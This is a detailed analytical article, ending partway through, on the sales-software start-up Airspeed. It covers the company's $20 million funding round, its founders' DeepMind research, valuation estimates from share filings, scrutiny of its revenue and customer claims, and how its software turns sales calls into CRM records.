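# Airspeed's $20 million funding round and how its AI sales agents work

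## Airspeed, its founders and how business sales teams work

On 4 June 2026 Airspeed, which has offices in London and New York, announced a $20 million Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital once it has customers. The investment firm DN Capital led the round. The money is for building and selling AI agents that do sales work "without waiting for a rep to notice", in the words of The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind duo raise $20 million to close the gap*.

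A rep is a sales representative, in this case one who sells to other businesses. "Go-to-market", or GTM, is the industry term for winning and keeping customers. In *Why we invested in Airspeed*, written for Vi Partners, another investor, Laplace (2026) says this work is done by sales teams, customer success teams (who look after customers after they buy) and the executives who oversee both. Together they make up the revenue team and are Airspeed's users.

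### One sale, from first call to contract

Suppose a firm sells expense-management software, and a manufacturer with 400 employees might buy it. The companies and figures are imaginary, but the steps are typical.

A junior salesperson phones and emails the manufacturer's finance department until somebody agrees to a meeting. She then creates a record in the customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where a company tracks its customers and possible sales. Salesforce and HubSpot are two well-known CRMs. The record has fields for the people involved, the value of the deal, the date it should close by, the next thing to do and the deal stage, which is the step the sale has reached. At this point the value is a guess, $60,000 a year, and the stage is "demo scheduled".

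A more senior rep takes over for the first long call. He asks what the manufacturer uses now, what annoys people about it, and who has to approve a purchase and when. Then he shows the product. The finance manager likes it, mentions that the current supplier's contract ends in September, and asks whether the software connects to the company's accounting system. The rep doesn't know and promises to follow up.

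After the call he ought to write up his notes, add the finance director as a contact, correct the closing date to September, set himself a task about the accounting system and move the deal to the next stage. Over the following weeks, the manufacturer's IT department sends a security questionnaire, the finance director asks for a written business case, and lawyers on both sides mark up the contract. Each step requires another document and another change to the record. When the manufacturer signs, the rep sets the stage to "closed won" and hands the customer to a colleague in customer success, who checks the CRM to find out what the rep promised.

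His manager, who was on none of the calls, depends on the same record. A common way to forecast sales is to multiply the value of each open deal by a probability attached to its stage. If the firm gives deals at the proposal stage a 50% chance, this one adds $30,000 to the forecast. If the finance manager stops answering emails, the forecast still includes that $30,000 until somebody notices and edits the record.

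Sales reps often don't follow up after a call. Adam Liska, Airspeed's co-founder and chief executive, described how this usually happens in a GTMnow interview, *From DeepMind to 200 Customers in 20 Countries*. The rep finishes the call and has perhaps five more conversations that day. The promised follow-up goes on a list, but the rep deals with email first, and three days later the buyer no longer feels any urgency. The deal still looks active in the CRM. The manager uses it to forecast sales, knowing that much of the forecast is guesswork, and the head of sales then has to explain the result to the board. Liska calls the distance between knowing what to do and doing it the "execution gap". A heavy workload widens the gap. According to The Shift's *the gtm gap nobody is closing yet*, a newsletter article based on another conversation with Liska, a rep with more than twenty deals can really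 attend to only five or six.

There are two separate failures here. In the first, the information exists but never reaches the database. The analyst firm Sacra says in its profile of the company that buyers raise objections, agree next steps and show interest during calls, but that the CRM often receives this information late, in a disorganised form or not at all. In the second, the rep never does what he promised, so there is nothing to record. Software that transcribes calls and fills in fields can fix the first failure but does little for the second, which leaves an opening for software that writes the follow-up itself. Liska sells software meant to fix this, and he gives no figures for how many deals are lost this way. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and anyone who has kept a shared database by hand will recognise it.

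### Language models, agents and the "system of action"

Conversation intelligence software records, transcribes and analyses sales calls. Liska gave GTMnow an example. Sales staff at one Airspeed customer kept telling their bosses that European buyers were unhappy with the company's SOC 2 compliance, which concerns audited security controls. The bosses did not believe them until they saw the same complaint across the analysed calls, many of which were in languages the bosses did not understand. They fixed the problem and, according to Liska, the market opened up.

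The analysis depends on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. A good one can summarise a call, answer questions about it or draft an email. The model's built-in knowledge comes from its training text, which normally doesn't include a given company's private calls, so the software around the model has to find the relevant material and put it into the request.

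AI researchers mostly use "agent" to mean a language model that has access to tools, such as a search function or an email account, and chooses each step based on the last one until it has finished a task. At Airspeed, an agent is a saved instruction that a language model carries out using company data, either when someone asks or automatically after a trigger such as the end of a call. The Shift reports that Liska sets two conditions for software that claims to be AI-native. Agents must be able to act inside the system, and the AI must make decisions at different steps instead of running through a hard-coded sequence. A saved instruction may or may not pass that test, depending on how much it leaves to the model.

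Airspeed presents its product as a new layer in this software. In the press release about the company's new name, Liska said revenue teams already have a system of record and a system of intelligence but lack "a system of action". The CRM is the system of record, and dashboards and call analysis are the system of intelligence. A system of action does the work that the other two show is needed. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Airspeed raises USD $20 million in Series A funding* that Liska repeated the line almost word for word when the funding came.

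This framing is the company's own, and its investors use versions of it. DN Capital's *Backing airspeed* describes three waves of business software and calls the middle one "Systems of Insight", while Laplace skips that wave, going directly from record to action. The company and both investors stand to gain if there is a new category that includes Airspeed.

The term "system of action" sorts software reasonably well in simple cases. In the example of the question about the accounting system, a CRM stores the rep's promise to answer, call analysis can warn him that the answer is three days late, and a system of action writes the email. But if the email sits in a drafts folder until the rep reads and sends it, he is still the one who acts, and the software has served as a good reminder. Airspeed also counts copying "September" from a call into the closing-date field as action, although this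 only updates the system of record. The label therefore covers jobs that differ greatly in how much they leave to the software and how serious a mistake would be.

### What the founders did before Airspeed

Liska researched the brain before he worked on language models. Liska and Gozzi (2016), working at a laboratory in Rovereto and the University of Trento, wrote about brain scans of mice in *Can Mouse Imaging Studies Bring Order to Autism Connectivity Chaos?* *Memorize or generalize?* (Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni, 2018) tested whether neural networks can learn skills separately and recombine them to solve new problems, and found that a small proportion partly manage it without special help. He spells his name Liška on his machine-learning papers. He has a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences and worked at Facebook and Spotify, according to The Next Web. At Spotify he worked on machine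 learning for audio, according to EU-Startups' *adam liska*.

Devang Agrawal, the chief technology officer, studied engineering at Cambridge and joined Apple in 2016. There he worked on conversation understanding for the voice assistant Siri, according to Asians in Tech's profile *Devang Agrawal*. He moved to DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, during the Covid pandemic. He lived near Liska, and the two met to talk about projects while the office was closed. Liska told GTMnow that they soon found they both wanted to build and sell products.

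Accounts of their jobs at DeepMind differ. Airspeed calls them former research scientists. DN Capital writes in its essay on the investment that they met as "Research Engineers", but calls them research scientists on its portfolio page. In 2023 Airspeed wrote of "former Google DeepMind and Apple engineers". AI laboratories often hire for the two roles separately. Scientists are expected to set research questions and engineers to build and run the experiments, though in practice the work overlaps. Two papers that list both men as authors show what they worked on but don't give their job titles.

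The earlier paper, *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), is about language models going out of date. The team of 14, which included Liska and Agrawal, trained one model on text from before the last months of 2017 and another on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on articles from those two years. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model gives to each actual next word. A perplexity of 20 is about as good as choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. The model with the older text did 6% worse on one collection of news, 8% worse on scientific abstracts and 16% worse on a larger collection of news, and the gap widened as the test articles got newer. A model 60% bigger was better overall but went out of date just as fast.

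A side experiment in that paper is more relevant to sales calls than the main result. The researchers asked questions about news from 2009 and supplied the article with each question. A model whose training text ended in 2008 scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as a model whose training text ran to the end of 2009. An outdated model can therefore handle new material as well as a newer one if it is given the text. Products that feed call transcripts to a language model rely on this.

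Finding the right material is harder. The second paper, *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022), tests this with about 8,800 human-written and 28,000 model-generated questions based on 14 years of news articles. The systems searched the articles for passages and answered from them. Adding new articles to the search index brought most of the improvement on recent questions, and also updating the language model brought some more. For questions about recent news, the passages found were typically 41 days away from the correct article when the system had dates to use, compared with 1,101 days when it had none.

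A sales database has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If the manufacturer names a budget of $60,000 in March and $40,000 in May, the software has to use the May figure. Liška and colleagues described handling such conflicts, where newer facts replace older ones, as an important direction they had not tackled.

So the founders had done serious research on a problem that underlies their product. Liska was one of four equally credited first authors on the second paper. There is little evidence for broader claims about their work. DN Capital says that the two worked at DeepMind on "understanding long conversations with high fidelity", but both papers use news, plus scientific abstracts in the first, and neither contains a conversation. They may have done such work without publishing it, and Agrawal's years on Siri are more relevant. Liska told GTMnow that they were on the Gemini team before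 it had that name, but this also rests on his word. Google announced its Gemini models in 2023, after both had left, and the largest model whose size the two papers give had 448 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Research on news articles also doesn't show whether Airspeed fills in a closing date correctly, or whether reps who use it sell more.

### From Glyphic to Airspeed

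Both men had left DeepMind by May 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *StreamingQA*, which appeared that month, lists their affiliation as "Glyphic AI, work done at DeepMind". Liska told GTMnow that people inside Google were unsure at the time whether language models would ever go into products, and that he and Agrawal had to leave to move fast. They set up in a small rented office in London.

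Their first product was an assistant, which Glyphic AI (2023) called an "AI copilot" when it announced its first outside funding that June. The company said the copilot would help sales teams analyse their dealings with customers, and described the problem as subjective and incomplete information in the CRM. Liska told London TechWatch that year that the product was still in closed beta, open only to customers from a waiting list. He wanted it to become a "consolidation layer", so that reps would no longer have to deal with more than ten tools a day. In March 2024, *Leaving DeepMind to found an AI startup* (2024), an episode of the podcast The StartUp to ScaleUp Game Plan, still introduced Glyphic as a co-pilot.

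The product's technology has changed more than its description. Airspeed first trained its own language models because the ones it could rent couldn't process enough text at once. It has since rebuilt the product several times so that it can switch to the best model, and it now uses several, choosing one for each task with its own tests. This changes the value of the founders' research background. Airspeed now benefits from other firms' progress in language models, as its rivals presumably do. Its own contribution is finding the right calls and emails to give the model and checking the output. Liska and Agrawal studied a problem close to the first of these at DeepMind.

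The company changed its name from Glyphic to Airspeed on 20 May 2026. "Glyphic" came from "hieroglyphic" and was meant to suggest language, but Liska said customers mostly wanted help with execution and speed. He also sat in front of his own sales staff and heard them spell the name out over the phone every day. On a customer help page, Airspeed (2026) wrote, "We outgrew Glyphic," and said that logins, data, prices and contracts would not change.

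Airspeed headlined its press release "the Next Era of AI-native GTM Execution", but also told customers in it that nothing about the product, team or roadmap had changed. Both can be true because the move from assistant to agents came before the new name. Customers were reportedly building their own agents on the platform from the start of 2026, when it was still called Glyphic. A couple of weeks after the name change, Liska told GTMnow that the pitch had been much the same for a year and a half or two years, though how urgently buyers wanted it had changed in the last six to eight months.

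## The $20 million round and the figures behind it

Vi Partners, Framework Venture Partners and Atlassian Ventures, the investment arm of the software company Atlassian, joined DN Capital in the Series A. Mitchell reported that Airspeed plans to spend the money on its technology, hiring around the world and a larger presence in the United States.

The American plan builds on the company's existing business in the US, which Liska told GTMnow had been its main market since about its third month. The founders did much of the early selling themselves, often in person. Six months after the first customer paid, Liska checked where the company's deals had come from and found that about 70% had started at events. One of the bigger early deals, with the pricing-software company Pricefx, began when he joined a random lunch table on the last day of a conference in Nashville. He doubts the share is still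 that high. But the founders can only do so much selling in person, and The Next Web lists go-to-market hiring among the uses of the new money.

Airspeed puts its total funding at "more than $25 million". That combines the new $20 million with the pre-seed round, a start-up's first outside money, that the company announced in June 2023. Glyphic AI gave the pre-seed amount as $5.5 million, BusinessCloud converted it to £4.3 million, and EU-Startups' *London-based Glyphic AI raises over €5 million to build an AI copilot* (2023) gave it in euros. The three figures match at the exchange rates of the time, so the two rounds total $25.5 million. Point72 Ventures led the pre-seed round, and the other backers included two Google managers, one of them the head of product at DeepMind.

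Airspeed named all four new investors and gave the full total in its 20 May press release about its change of name, two weeks before it announced the new round. The company's share filings explain why, and they also largely establish what the investors paid for their stake, which the announcement left out.

### What the share filings imply about the price

A British company must tell Companies House, the public register, when it issues new shares. In early May 2026, Airspeed's legal name on the register was still Glyphic AI Limited. CompTrack's *GLYPHIC AI LIMITED*, an unofficial copy of the register entry, lists the share issues. The site also credits this company of 11 employees with revenue of £142.3 million and a staff of 1,247, which are evidently placeholder figures, but the share numbers are more credible because they add up exactly.

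After an issue of shares on 2 January 2026, the company's share capital was £153.66743. This counts each share at its nominal value, a token face value unrelated to its price. If the nominal value is £0.00001, there were 15,366,743 shares. CompTrack's total for shares issued to investors up to then is 5,366,743, which leaves exactly 10 million. Five million for each founder also fits the 37.3% that CompTrack gives for each of them, if that percentage dates from just before the January issue. After another issue on 24 March, the share capital was £186.64197, or 18,664,197 shares at the same nominal value.

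| Shares | Number | Price per share | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' shares (inferred) | 10,000,000 | | |
| Issued to investors before 2026, mostly in July 2022 | 3,388,269 | £1.323 | £4.48 million |
| Issued on 2 January 2026 | 1,978,474 | £2.809 | £5.56 million |
| Issued on 24 March 2026 | 3,297,454 | not listed | £9.26 million at January's price |
| Total | 18,664,197 | | |

The March share price is missing. If it was the same as January's, the two share issues of 2026 raised £14.82 million in total. UKTN's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raise £14.9m for Airspeed* (2026) gives the value of the $20 million round as £14.9 million. The two figures differ by less than 1%, so the Series A very probably consisted of these two issues at the same price.

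Multiplying all 18.66 million shares by £2.809 then values the company at £52.4 million, or about $70 million, after the investment. Before the new money went in, it was worth about $50 million on the same basis. The new investors hold 28%. (The general rule is to divide the money by the stake it bought. Had the investors received only 20% for their $20 million, the company would have been worth $100 million.)

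The lower valuation is much more likely than the other one the filings allow, about $113 million. That figure assumes that January's £5.56 million was a separate investment and that the March shares alone brought in $20 million, at about £4.52 each. Airspeed would then have raised about $33 million in all, which it would hardly describe as "more than $25 million".

This valuation still isn't exact. Start-ups usually promise staff options on shares that don't exist yet, and investors normally count these when they agree a price. If options made up a tenth of the enlarged total, the valuation would be nearer $78 million. The filings also mention different classes of shares and a change in the rights attached to them. Venture investors commonly receive a class that lets them get their money back first if the company is sold. If the Series A investors have this right and Airspeed were sold for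 $20 million, they could take all of it and leave the founders with nothing. Multiplying the newest share price by the total number of shares ignores this, so it overstates the value of the founders' shares.

Thomas Rubens, a partner at DN Capital, became a director on 2 January, the day of the first issue. DN Capital had therefore almost certainly invested five months before Airspeed told the press, and the rest of the money had arrived by the end of March. Start-ups often delay such news, and Airspeed seems to have wanted its new name in place first. DN Capital's essay on the investment cites a rise in agent use between January and April, but this happened after Rubens joined the board, so it can't have been a reason for the firm's first investment.

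The same filings show that the pre-seed investors paid most of their money on 8 July 2022, two months after the founders registered the company and nearly a year before the announcement. They paid £1.323 a share, which valued the company at about £17.7 million when it must have had little more than two DeepMind researchers and a plan. The share price slightly more than doubled over the next three and a half years. That is a modest rise compared with the claimed quadrupling of revenue in one year, but the 2022 price was based on some of the success investors expected, not on revenue.

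### Why the investors bought in

DN Capital met the founders through GetAccept, a sales-software company that it had already backed and that was an early Airspeed customer. According to The Next Web, Agrawal says the relationship began at a customer event in Stockholm, where DN Capital saw how keen the users were. Both accounts may be true. Either way, DN Capital could ask people it knew about Airspeed, which is better than relying on a list of happy customers supplied by the company.

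DN Capital reports that its portfolio companies "loved the platform, and churn was zero", and one user told the firm, "I would quit if you took Airspeed from me". Churn is the share of customers who cancel over a period. The zero appears to cover only DN Capital's portfolio companies, not Airspeed's whole customer base, because the preceding sentence is about them. DN Capital doesn't say how many companies it means or how long they had been using the product. If there were five, and each had a 10% chance of leaving within a year, there would still be a 59% chance that none of them left. Zero churn is therefore weak evidence by itself, even if users do love the product.

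GetAccept also has a business reason to like the product. Customers of both companies can put call recordings and summaries from Airspeed into GetAccept's Deal Rooms, online spaces that a seller shares with a buyer, so GetAccept's own product becomes more useful if Airspeed does well. GetAccept was also the customer that made the introduction, and DN Capital partly owned it. The best-documented recommendation therefore came from a company with an interest in Airspeed's success, though that does not make its opinion false.

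The rest of DN Capital's case is about the technology. The firm thinks every company lacks a complete, structured account of how its customers behave, and that product, marketing and support teams would use one as much as salespeople. Building one means capturing conversations without losing details and never acting on stale information. DN Capital calls these research problems first and product problems second, which is an argument for backing researchers. The argument is fair, given what the founders published on out-of-date information, but it would be stronger if the essay included a measurement of how often the product gets a detail wrong.

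Vi Partners put more weight on people. Laplace singles out the coaching part of the product, which looks for what the best salespeople do on calls and suggests it to their colleagues. He writes that average performers "improve quickly" but gives no figure. He says the founders' understanding of the people who use the software convinced the firm most, and he supports this with praise from unnamed customers. One of them called Airspeed the "best thing we brought into the company". In the funding announcement, Laplace quoted a customer from a reference call as saying almost the same thing, so both quotes may come from the same person. A lukewarm reference would have been a bad sign, but praise is expected because companies generally choose which customers an investor speaks to on such calls.

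Atlassian Ventures is a different sort of investor because its parent sells software for office teams, including the project tracker Jira. Georgia Zhang, who runs the fund, told Mitchell that the next wave of business AI belongs to agents that "act on deep context", and that Atlassian sees the same shift in its own business. The Next Web notes that Atlassian has been building agents around its own products and may regard sales as a neighbouring market. The fund hasn't said how much it invested. Atlassian's *Funding the future of AI, Cloud, and Work* offers early companies between $1 million and $5 million, along with preferred placement on Atlassian's websites and access to its customer events. If the fund kept to that range, it supplied at most a quarter of the round and owns between 1% and 7% of Airspeed. Airspeed found its first customers at conferences, so access to Atlassian's events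 may be worth as much to it as the cash. Mitchell quotes nobody from Framework.

All of these firms wrote or spoke after they had bought their shares, and good publicity helps Airspeed win customers and raise its next round at a higher price, so their essays are more or less advertisements. The purchase is better evidence, since investors normally see accounts and contracts that outsiders can't, and these investors paid a substantial price after looking. But they could have bought without thinking Airspeed will probably succeed. A fund that gave the company a 10% chance of becoming worth $1.5 billion, and otherwise expected to lose everything, would put the company's average value at $150 million and so would gladly buy at $70 million.

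### Revenue, customers and agents

Airspeed says its revenue grew fourfold in twelve months but does not disclose the starting figure. Growing from $250,000 to $1 million is far easier than growing from $2.5 million to $10 million, though both are fourfold increases. Sacra, which estimates revenue for many private companies, gives no figure for Airspeed.

Small British companies don't have to publish their turnover, and Glyphic AI Limited didn't, but its liabilities give some indication of it. CompTrack lists total liabilities of only £119,150 in the latest accounts, filed in December 2025. Business customers often pay for a year of software in advance, and accountants treat the part the supplier hasn't yet earned as a liability. If every customer had paid that way, at dates spread evenly over the year, that figure would have included about half a year's revenue, so annual revenue could have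 been no more than about £240,000. That limit doesn't hold if Airspeed mostly billed by the month, or if another company in the group signed the American contracts. Still, the accounts most naturally suggest that revenue started small, which would make a fourfold rise good but unremarkable for a start-up at this stage.

Those accounts also show net assets of £1.89 million, down £1.12 million on the year before. Investors had put in about £4.5 million, so the company had used up roughly £2.6 million in all, which seems modest for a business that reported more than 180 customers the following May. At the latest year's rate, £14.8 million would last 13 years. But the company evidently intends to spend much faster now, so its past spending is a poor guide to its finances in 2027.

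"Revenue" may also cover more than subscriptions. According to Sacra, Airspeed publishes no prices, and its contracts combine a software fee with a separate setup charge. If it signed 100 customers in a year, each paying $20,000 for the software and $10,000 for setup, it would take in $3 million, but $1 million of that wouldn't recur the next year unless it signed another 100 customers. A company that adds many customers at once will show faster growth in total revenue than in recurring revenue, which is what investors mostly pay for.

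The customer count is easier to believe but not much more informative. Airspeed claimed "180+" on 20 May, The Next Web wrote "close to 200" on 4 June, and DN Capital says 200. These look like the same number rounded differently, though 20 companies may have signed up in a fortnight. The customers Airspeed names are real software businesses. Besides Pricefx, they include Persona, which checks people's identities online, and Qdrant, which makes databases for AI systems.

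The announcement doesn't say whether the 200 customers include companies on a trial. RevGenius' *Airspeed*, a page of offers for members of a community of sales professionals, advertises a two-month free trial, and Liska told GTMnow that the company ran many trials in its early days. The announcement also doesn't say how many people use the product at each company, so the size of the business is hard to judge from the customer count alone.

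Airspeed says its customers built "thousands" of agents in the first four months of 2026. With 200 customers, 2,000 agents would average ten per customer, and 6,000 would average thirty. Because these agents are saved instructions, a manager could create several in an afternoon and stop using them within days. Airspeed hasn't disclosed how many are still in use after a month, which would be more informative.

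The number of times agents carried out their instructions each month, which the company calls runs, nearly tripled between January and April. Tripling in three months means growing by about 44% a month. That pace can't last long, because it would multiply monthly runs by 81 in a year. The company doesn't say how many runs there were in January.

The number of runs is a better figure than the number of agents because it measures use, but a person doesn't have to start each run. If a manager sets one agent to run after every call, a sales team of 20 people who each make five calls a day will produce 2,000 runs in a month of 20 working days. A handful of large customers switching on automatic agents could triple the total even if nobody else used the product more. The rise could also reflect broad and growing interest. A breakdown by customer would distinguish the two explanations.

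More runs don't necessarily bring in more money. Revenue that quadruples in a year grows by an average of 12% a month, far below 44%. Sacra infers from Airspeed's terms that customers pay a basic subscription, plus extra charges if they exceed a set capacity. Airspeed pays other firms for the language models, so every run costs it money. If most customers stay within their allowance, more runs raise its costs but not its income.

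### Foleon's $193,000

The announcement gives figures for the product's value to only one customer, Foleon, an Amsterdam company whose software turns static PDFs into interactive documents. Foleon said it saved more than $193,000 and recovered six hours per rep per week in its first 90 days with the product, Mitchell reported.

Six hours a week over 90 days comes to about 77 hours per rep. For that time alone to account for the money, Foleon would need 50 reps who cost $50 an hour, or 25 who cost $100. It has about 30 sellers, so each would have to cost about $83 an hour, or roughly $173,000 over a full working year. That is a lot for a team that includes account managers and customer success staff, though it's possible if the figure covers commission, taxes and overheads.

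Foleon's earlier account is harder to reconcile with the claim. It appears in a customer story that Glyphic published on its website on 22 October, before the company changed its name. The main source is Mathew Fitzgerald, who is responsible for equipping and training Foleon's sales staff. According to the story, sellers used to spend about 25 hours a month preparing for meetings, writing notes, updating the CRM and following up, and the product cut this by a third, saving each seller eight hours a month.

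Six hours a week is 26 hours a month. That is more than three times the earlier saving, and slightly more than all the time the sellers had spent on this work. The two figures can't both describe the same tasks over the same period. Somebody may have confused weeks with months, or the newer figure may include other work, such as researching customers, that later versions of the product took over. But the newer figure supposedly covers Foleon's first 90 days, which makes the second explanation less likely.

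With the older figure of eight hours a month, the $193,000 no longer fits either. Eight hours a month for 30 people over three months is 720 hours, which works out to $268 an hour. That is over half a million dollars per person per year, more than any ordinary sales team costs. At $50 an hour, the time would be worth $36,000, leaving $157,000 unexplained. Some could come from managers, since Glyphic claims in a later version of the story that they spent 90% less time reviewing recordings. Cancelled subscriptions to other software could account for more. Another possibility is that a yearly projection became a 90-day result before it reached the press release. Over a full year, eight hours a month for 30 people is 2,880 hours, which would be worth $193,000 at a believable $67 an hour. This is a guess, but it fits the numbers better than the announcement does.

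The wording of the customer story also changed. In the first version, Fitzgerald says the business case was simple: "give reps 8 hours back per month." In the later one, the same quotation reads "give reps time back", the kind of edit companies often make to testimonials. The original wording doesn't make clear whether Foleon measured the eight hours as a result or used them as a target to justify the purchase. Neither version explains how anyone counted the hours.

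The saved time is also worth $193,000 to Foleon only if it employs fewer people than it otherwise would, or if the reps use the extra hours to sell more. Neither version of the story gives sales figures from before and after, or compares the reps with others who did without the software. The more modest parts of the account are easier to accept, partly because people do drop software that wastes their time. Fitzgerald, who began as a sceptic, says the whole sales team was using the product after one training session, when he had planned for months.

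The story hints at Airspeed's prices, because Fitzgerald says the product paid for itself in under two months. At eight hours a month each, 30 sellers save 480 hours in two months, worth $24,000 at $50 an hour or $40,000 at $83. If he meant that these savings covered a year's subscription, Foleon was paying less than those amounts a year. Two hundred customers on similar terms would bring in less than $5 million a year at the lower hourly rate and less than $8 million at the higher. Foleon may not be typical, and these figures are upper limits, not estimates. They are consistent with the small liabilities in the accounts, and they suggest that investors paid at least nine times annual revenue for their shares.

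### Since the summer

Simplify's *Airspeed*, a company profile on a jobs website, reports a rollout to 100 sales reps in July 2026, after the round. That would be more than three times the size of Foleon's team, but the profile doesn't name the customer. It also reports 12 badges from the software-review site G2 that summer. In November the profile still listed total funding of $25.5 million over two rounds, so it had recorded no new money since June.

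Simplify's staffing figures for Airspeed are alarming if taken literally. They show headcount falling by 48% in six months but rising by 31% over the year. A company that started with 100 employees would have grown to about 250 and then shrunk to 131, while raising $20 million to hire people. Simplify also labeled the company "Significant Headcount Growth" but listed no open jobs there.

Sites like this often count employees from online profiles, and the change of name in May could easily have split the staff between two company pages. That is a more likely explanation than a mass layoff. The other headcount figures don't agree either. Mitchell reported in June that headcount had doubled in a year, which would mean about 22 people if it started from the 11 employees in the accounts, while Simplify lists the company as having 51 to 200. Some of the gap may be American staff whom the British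 company doesn't employ.

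## How a sales call becomes a record in the customer database

Before an agent can help with a deal, Airspeed has to record what the buyer said and file it under the right customer. In the imaginary sale described earlier, for example, the rep demonstrates expense-management software to a manufacturer on a call. So far, the CRM contains a guessed deal value of $60,000 and the stage "demo scheduled".

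Suppose the call takes place by video on Tuesday 12 May. The finance manager says, "Our contract with the current supplier ends in September." Later she adds, "We could probably find forty thousand for this, if our finance director agrees." Before they hang up, the rep says, "I'll check whether we connect to your accounting system and email you by Thursday."

### Recording the call

The rep connects his Google or Outlook calendar, which Airspeed uses to find calls to join. He can choose to record external meetings, internal ones, only those he has accepted or only those he hosts, although a customer's administrators can make some of these choices for everyone. When the demo starts, the software joins the Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams call as a visible participant. Airspeed can also import recordings from phone systems such as Aircall and from other sales software, including its larger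 rival Gong.

A rep records in-person meetings on his phone. In the version that Glyphic documented in April 2026, he taps a record button, puts the phone where it can pick up everyone, and stops the recording when the meeting ends. The file then uploads automatically. He can then type in who was there, and saving the names starts any automatic CRM updates. A conference dinner may have no calendar invitation to supply those names, so the rep has to remember to record it and list the guests.

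Some conversations are never recorded. If the finance manager rings the rep's own mobile on Friday to say that the budget has gone, Airspeed has nothing to analyse, and the CRM still contains what she said on Tuesday. A rep who records only the meetings he hosts will miss those that customers organise. Automatic recording can also leave unrecorded calls worse documented than before. In a September 2024 review on G2's *Airspeed Reviews*, one user wrote that clients who host calls don't always allow recording. The reviewer had come to rely on the software so much that on those calls they could fail to take notes or remember what they had promised.

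### Turning speech into text

Speech recognition software picks the words most likely to have produced a sound, so it tends to mistake unusual names for ordinary words. Airspeed's *Transcription Vocabulary* gives the example of a product called "Synapse" that comes out as "send a piece". The mistake then spreads to summaries and search results. Administrators can add such terms to a list, which makes the software more likely to choose them on later calls but doesn't correct old transcripts. The list can't contain digits, so it is little help with prices. Airspeed also gives the software the participants' names, their company and a description of the customer's product.

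Researchers usually measure transcription accuracy by word error rate, the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The three sentences from the demo contain 36 words. If the software transcribes the finance manager's "forty thousand" as "fourteen thousand", the error rate is only 1 in 36, or 2.8%, but the budget is wrong by $26,000. Dropping "the" and "our" from her first sentence instead would double the error rate but do no harm. A buyer should therefore ask how often the software gets names, dates and amounts right. Airspeed's help page on transcription doesn't give an error rate for these or for words in general.

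The software must also work out who said what. An account executive complained on G2 in July 2025 that Glyphic did this unreliably. When asked whether the buyer or the seller brought up price first, it gave the wrong answer on three of five calls because the transcript had mixed up the speakers. Five calls are far too few to estimate an error rate, since three failures are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The complaint still matters because word error rate doesn't usually count this kind of mistake. A transcript could get every word of the demo right but wrongly show the finance manager promising to check the accounting system.

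### Finding the right deal

Airspeed next chooses the CRM record the call belongs to. According to Airspeed's *HubSpot integration*, the software matches the outside participants' email addresses to HubSpot contacts and collects the deals attached to those contacts. If it finds no deals, it considers every deal attached to the participants' company. It then chooses by date, preferring a deal that was open before the call and is still open, then one that closed on the day of the call, then one created within two weeks after the call.

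Glyphic's *Salesforce integration* describes nearly the same method, except that it gives preference to deals where a participant is the primary contact. Airspeed's *Dialpad Integration* explains that the software uses phone numbers and the calendar for phone calls made through Dialpad.

The demo is easy to match because the manufacturer has one open deal. It would be harder if the manufacturer's American subsidiary were also considering the software and the finance manager were a contact on both deals. If both deals were open before the call, the published HubSpot rules include no way to choose between them. Administrators can limit the sync to certain pipelines, the sequences of stages that many companies set up for different lines of business, but this helps only if the two deals are in different pipelines.

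Personal email addresses cause another problem. A head of sales and marketing wrote on G2 in May 2025 that the software can't tag a guest's company if the guest joins from a Gmail account and doesn't mention an employer. Staff sometimes get round this by asking guests at the start of the call to confirm where they work. If Airspeed can't match a call, it creates no task in the CRM but still shows the task on its own page for the call, so the failure is easy to spot. A wrong match is worse, because the September date and the $40,000 end up in another deal, where nobody working on this one will look for them.

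### What the language model extracts

Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google analyze the call, according to Sacra. They receive the transcript, CRM data, earlier calls and logged emails. From the demo, they should produce a summary and one task for the rep. Each task links to the moment in the recording when somebody made the commitment, according to Airspeed's *The Call Page*, so checking it takes seconds.

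The models also answer questions set by the customer, which Airspeed calls Custom Insights. According to Airspeed's *Custom Insights*, an administrator writes each question as a prompt, and can restrict it to certain teams or types of call and choose a CRM field for the answer. Suggestions in Airspeed's *Inspiration for Custom Insights* include the prospect's headcount and CRM. Other customers follow a sales checklist such as BANT (budget, authority, need and timing).

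Suppose the expense-software firm has three Custom Insights. The first is a question about the prospect's current supplier, and the answer fills a text field. The second is about which systems the product must connect to, and the answer determines which options are ticked in a list. The third is "What is the prospect's budget?", and the answer fills in the deal's value.

The third prompt is badly worded. The finance manager said that they could "probably" find the money if somebody else agreed, but the natural short answer is $40,000. A number field can't hold the word "probably", even if the model detects the hedge. A better prompt would ask what budget the prospect has confirmed and who confirmed it, and tell the model to leave the answer blank if nobody has confirmed one. The administrator writes the prompt once for every call it covers, so a poor prompt can cause hundreds of tentative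 remarks to be recorded as facts until someone corrects it.

Tasks carry the same risk. If the rep says he "might be able to do something on price", a careless summary can turn that into a task to send a discount. He can catch the mistake if he opens the link to the recording.

### What goes into the CRM

Administrators decide what Airspeed may write to the CRM, using a panel described in Airspeed's *CRM Preferences*. It has five main switches for this.

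| Setting | What Airspeed writes | Who controls it | What happens to existing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | The call summary | Administrators | Each call adds a new note and leaves old ones alone |
| Tasks | One task for each action from the call | Administrators, then each user | Adds new tasks; later edits in Airspeed don't reach the CRM |
| Meetings (HubSpot) or calls (Salesforce) | A record of the call, with its summary | Administrators | Adds a record or updates one that is already there |
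| Custom Insights | Answers, in the chosen fields | Administrators | Depends on the type of field and the chosen rule |
| New contacts | A contact for each unknown outside participant | Administrators | Adds only people the CRM doesn't already have |

Meeting and call records are the only entries the software routinely changes even though another system may have created them. If Salesforce already has an activity with the same date, title and customer, the software adds the summary to it to avoid a duplicate. Two calls on the same day with the same title and guests could presumably end up in one record. In Salesforce, an unknown participant whose company isn't in the database becomes a "lead" (an unsorted prospect) instead of a contact.

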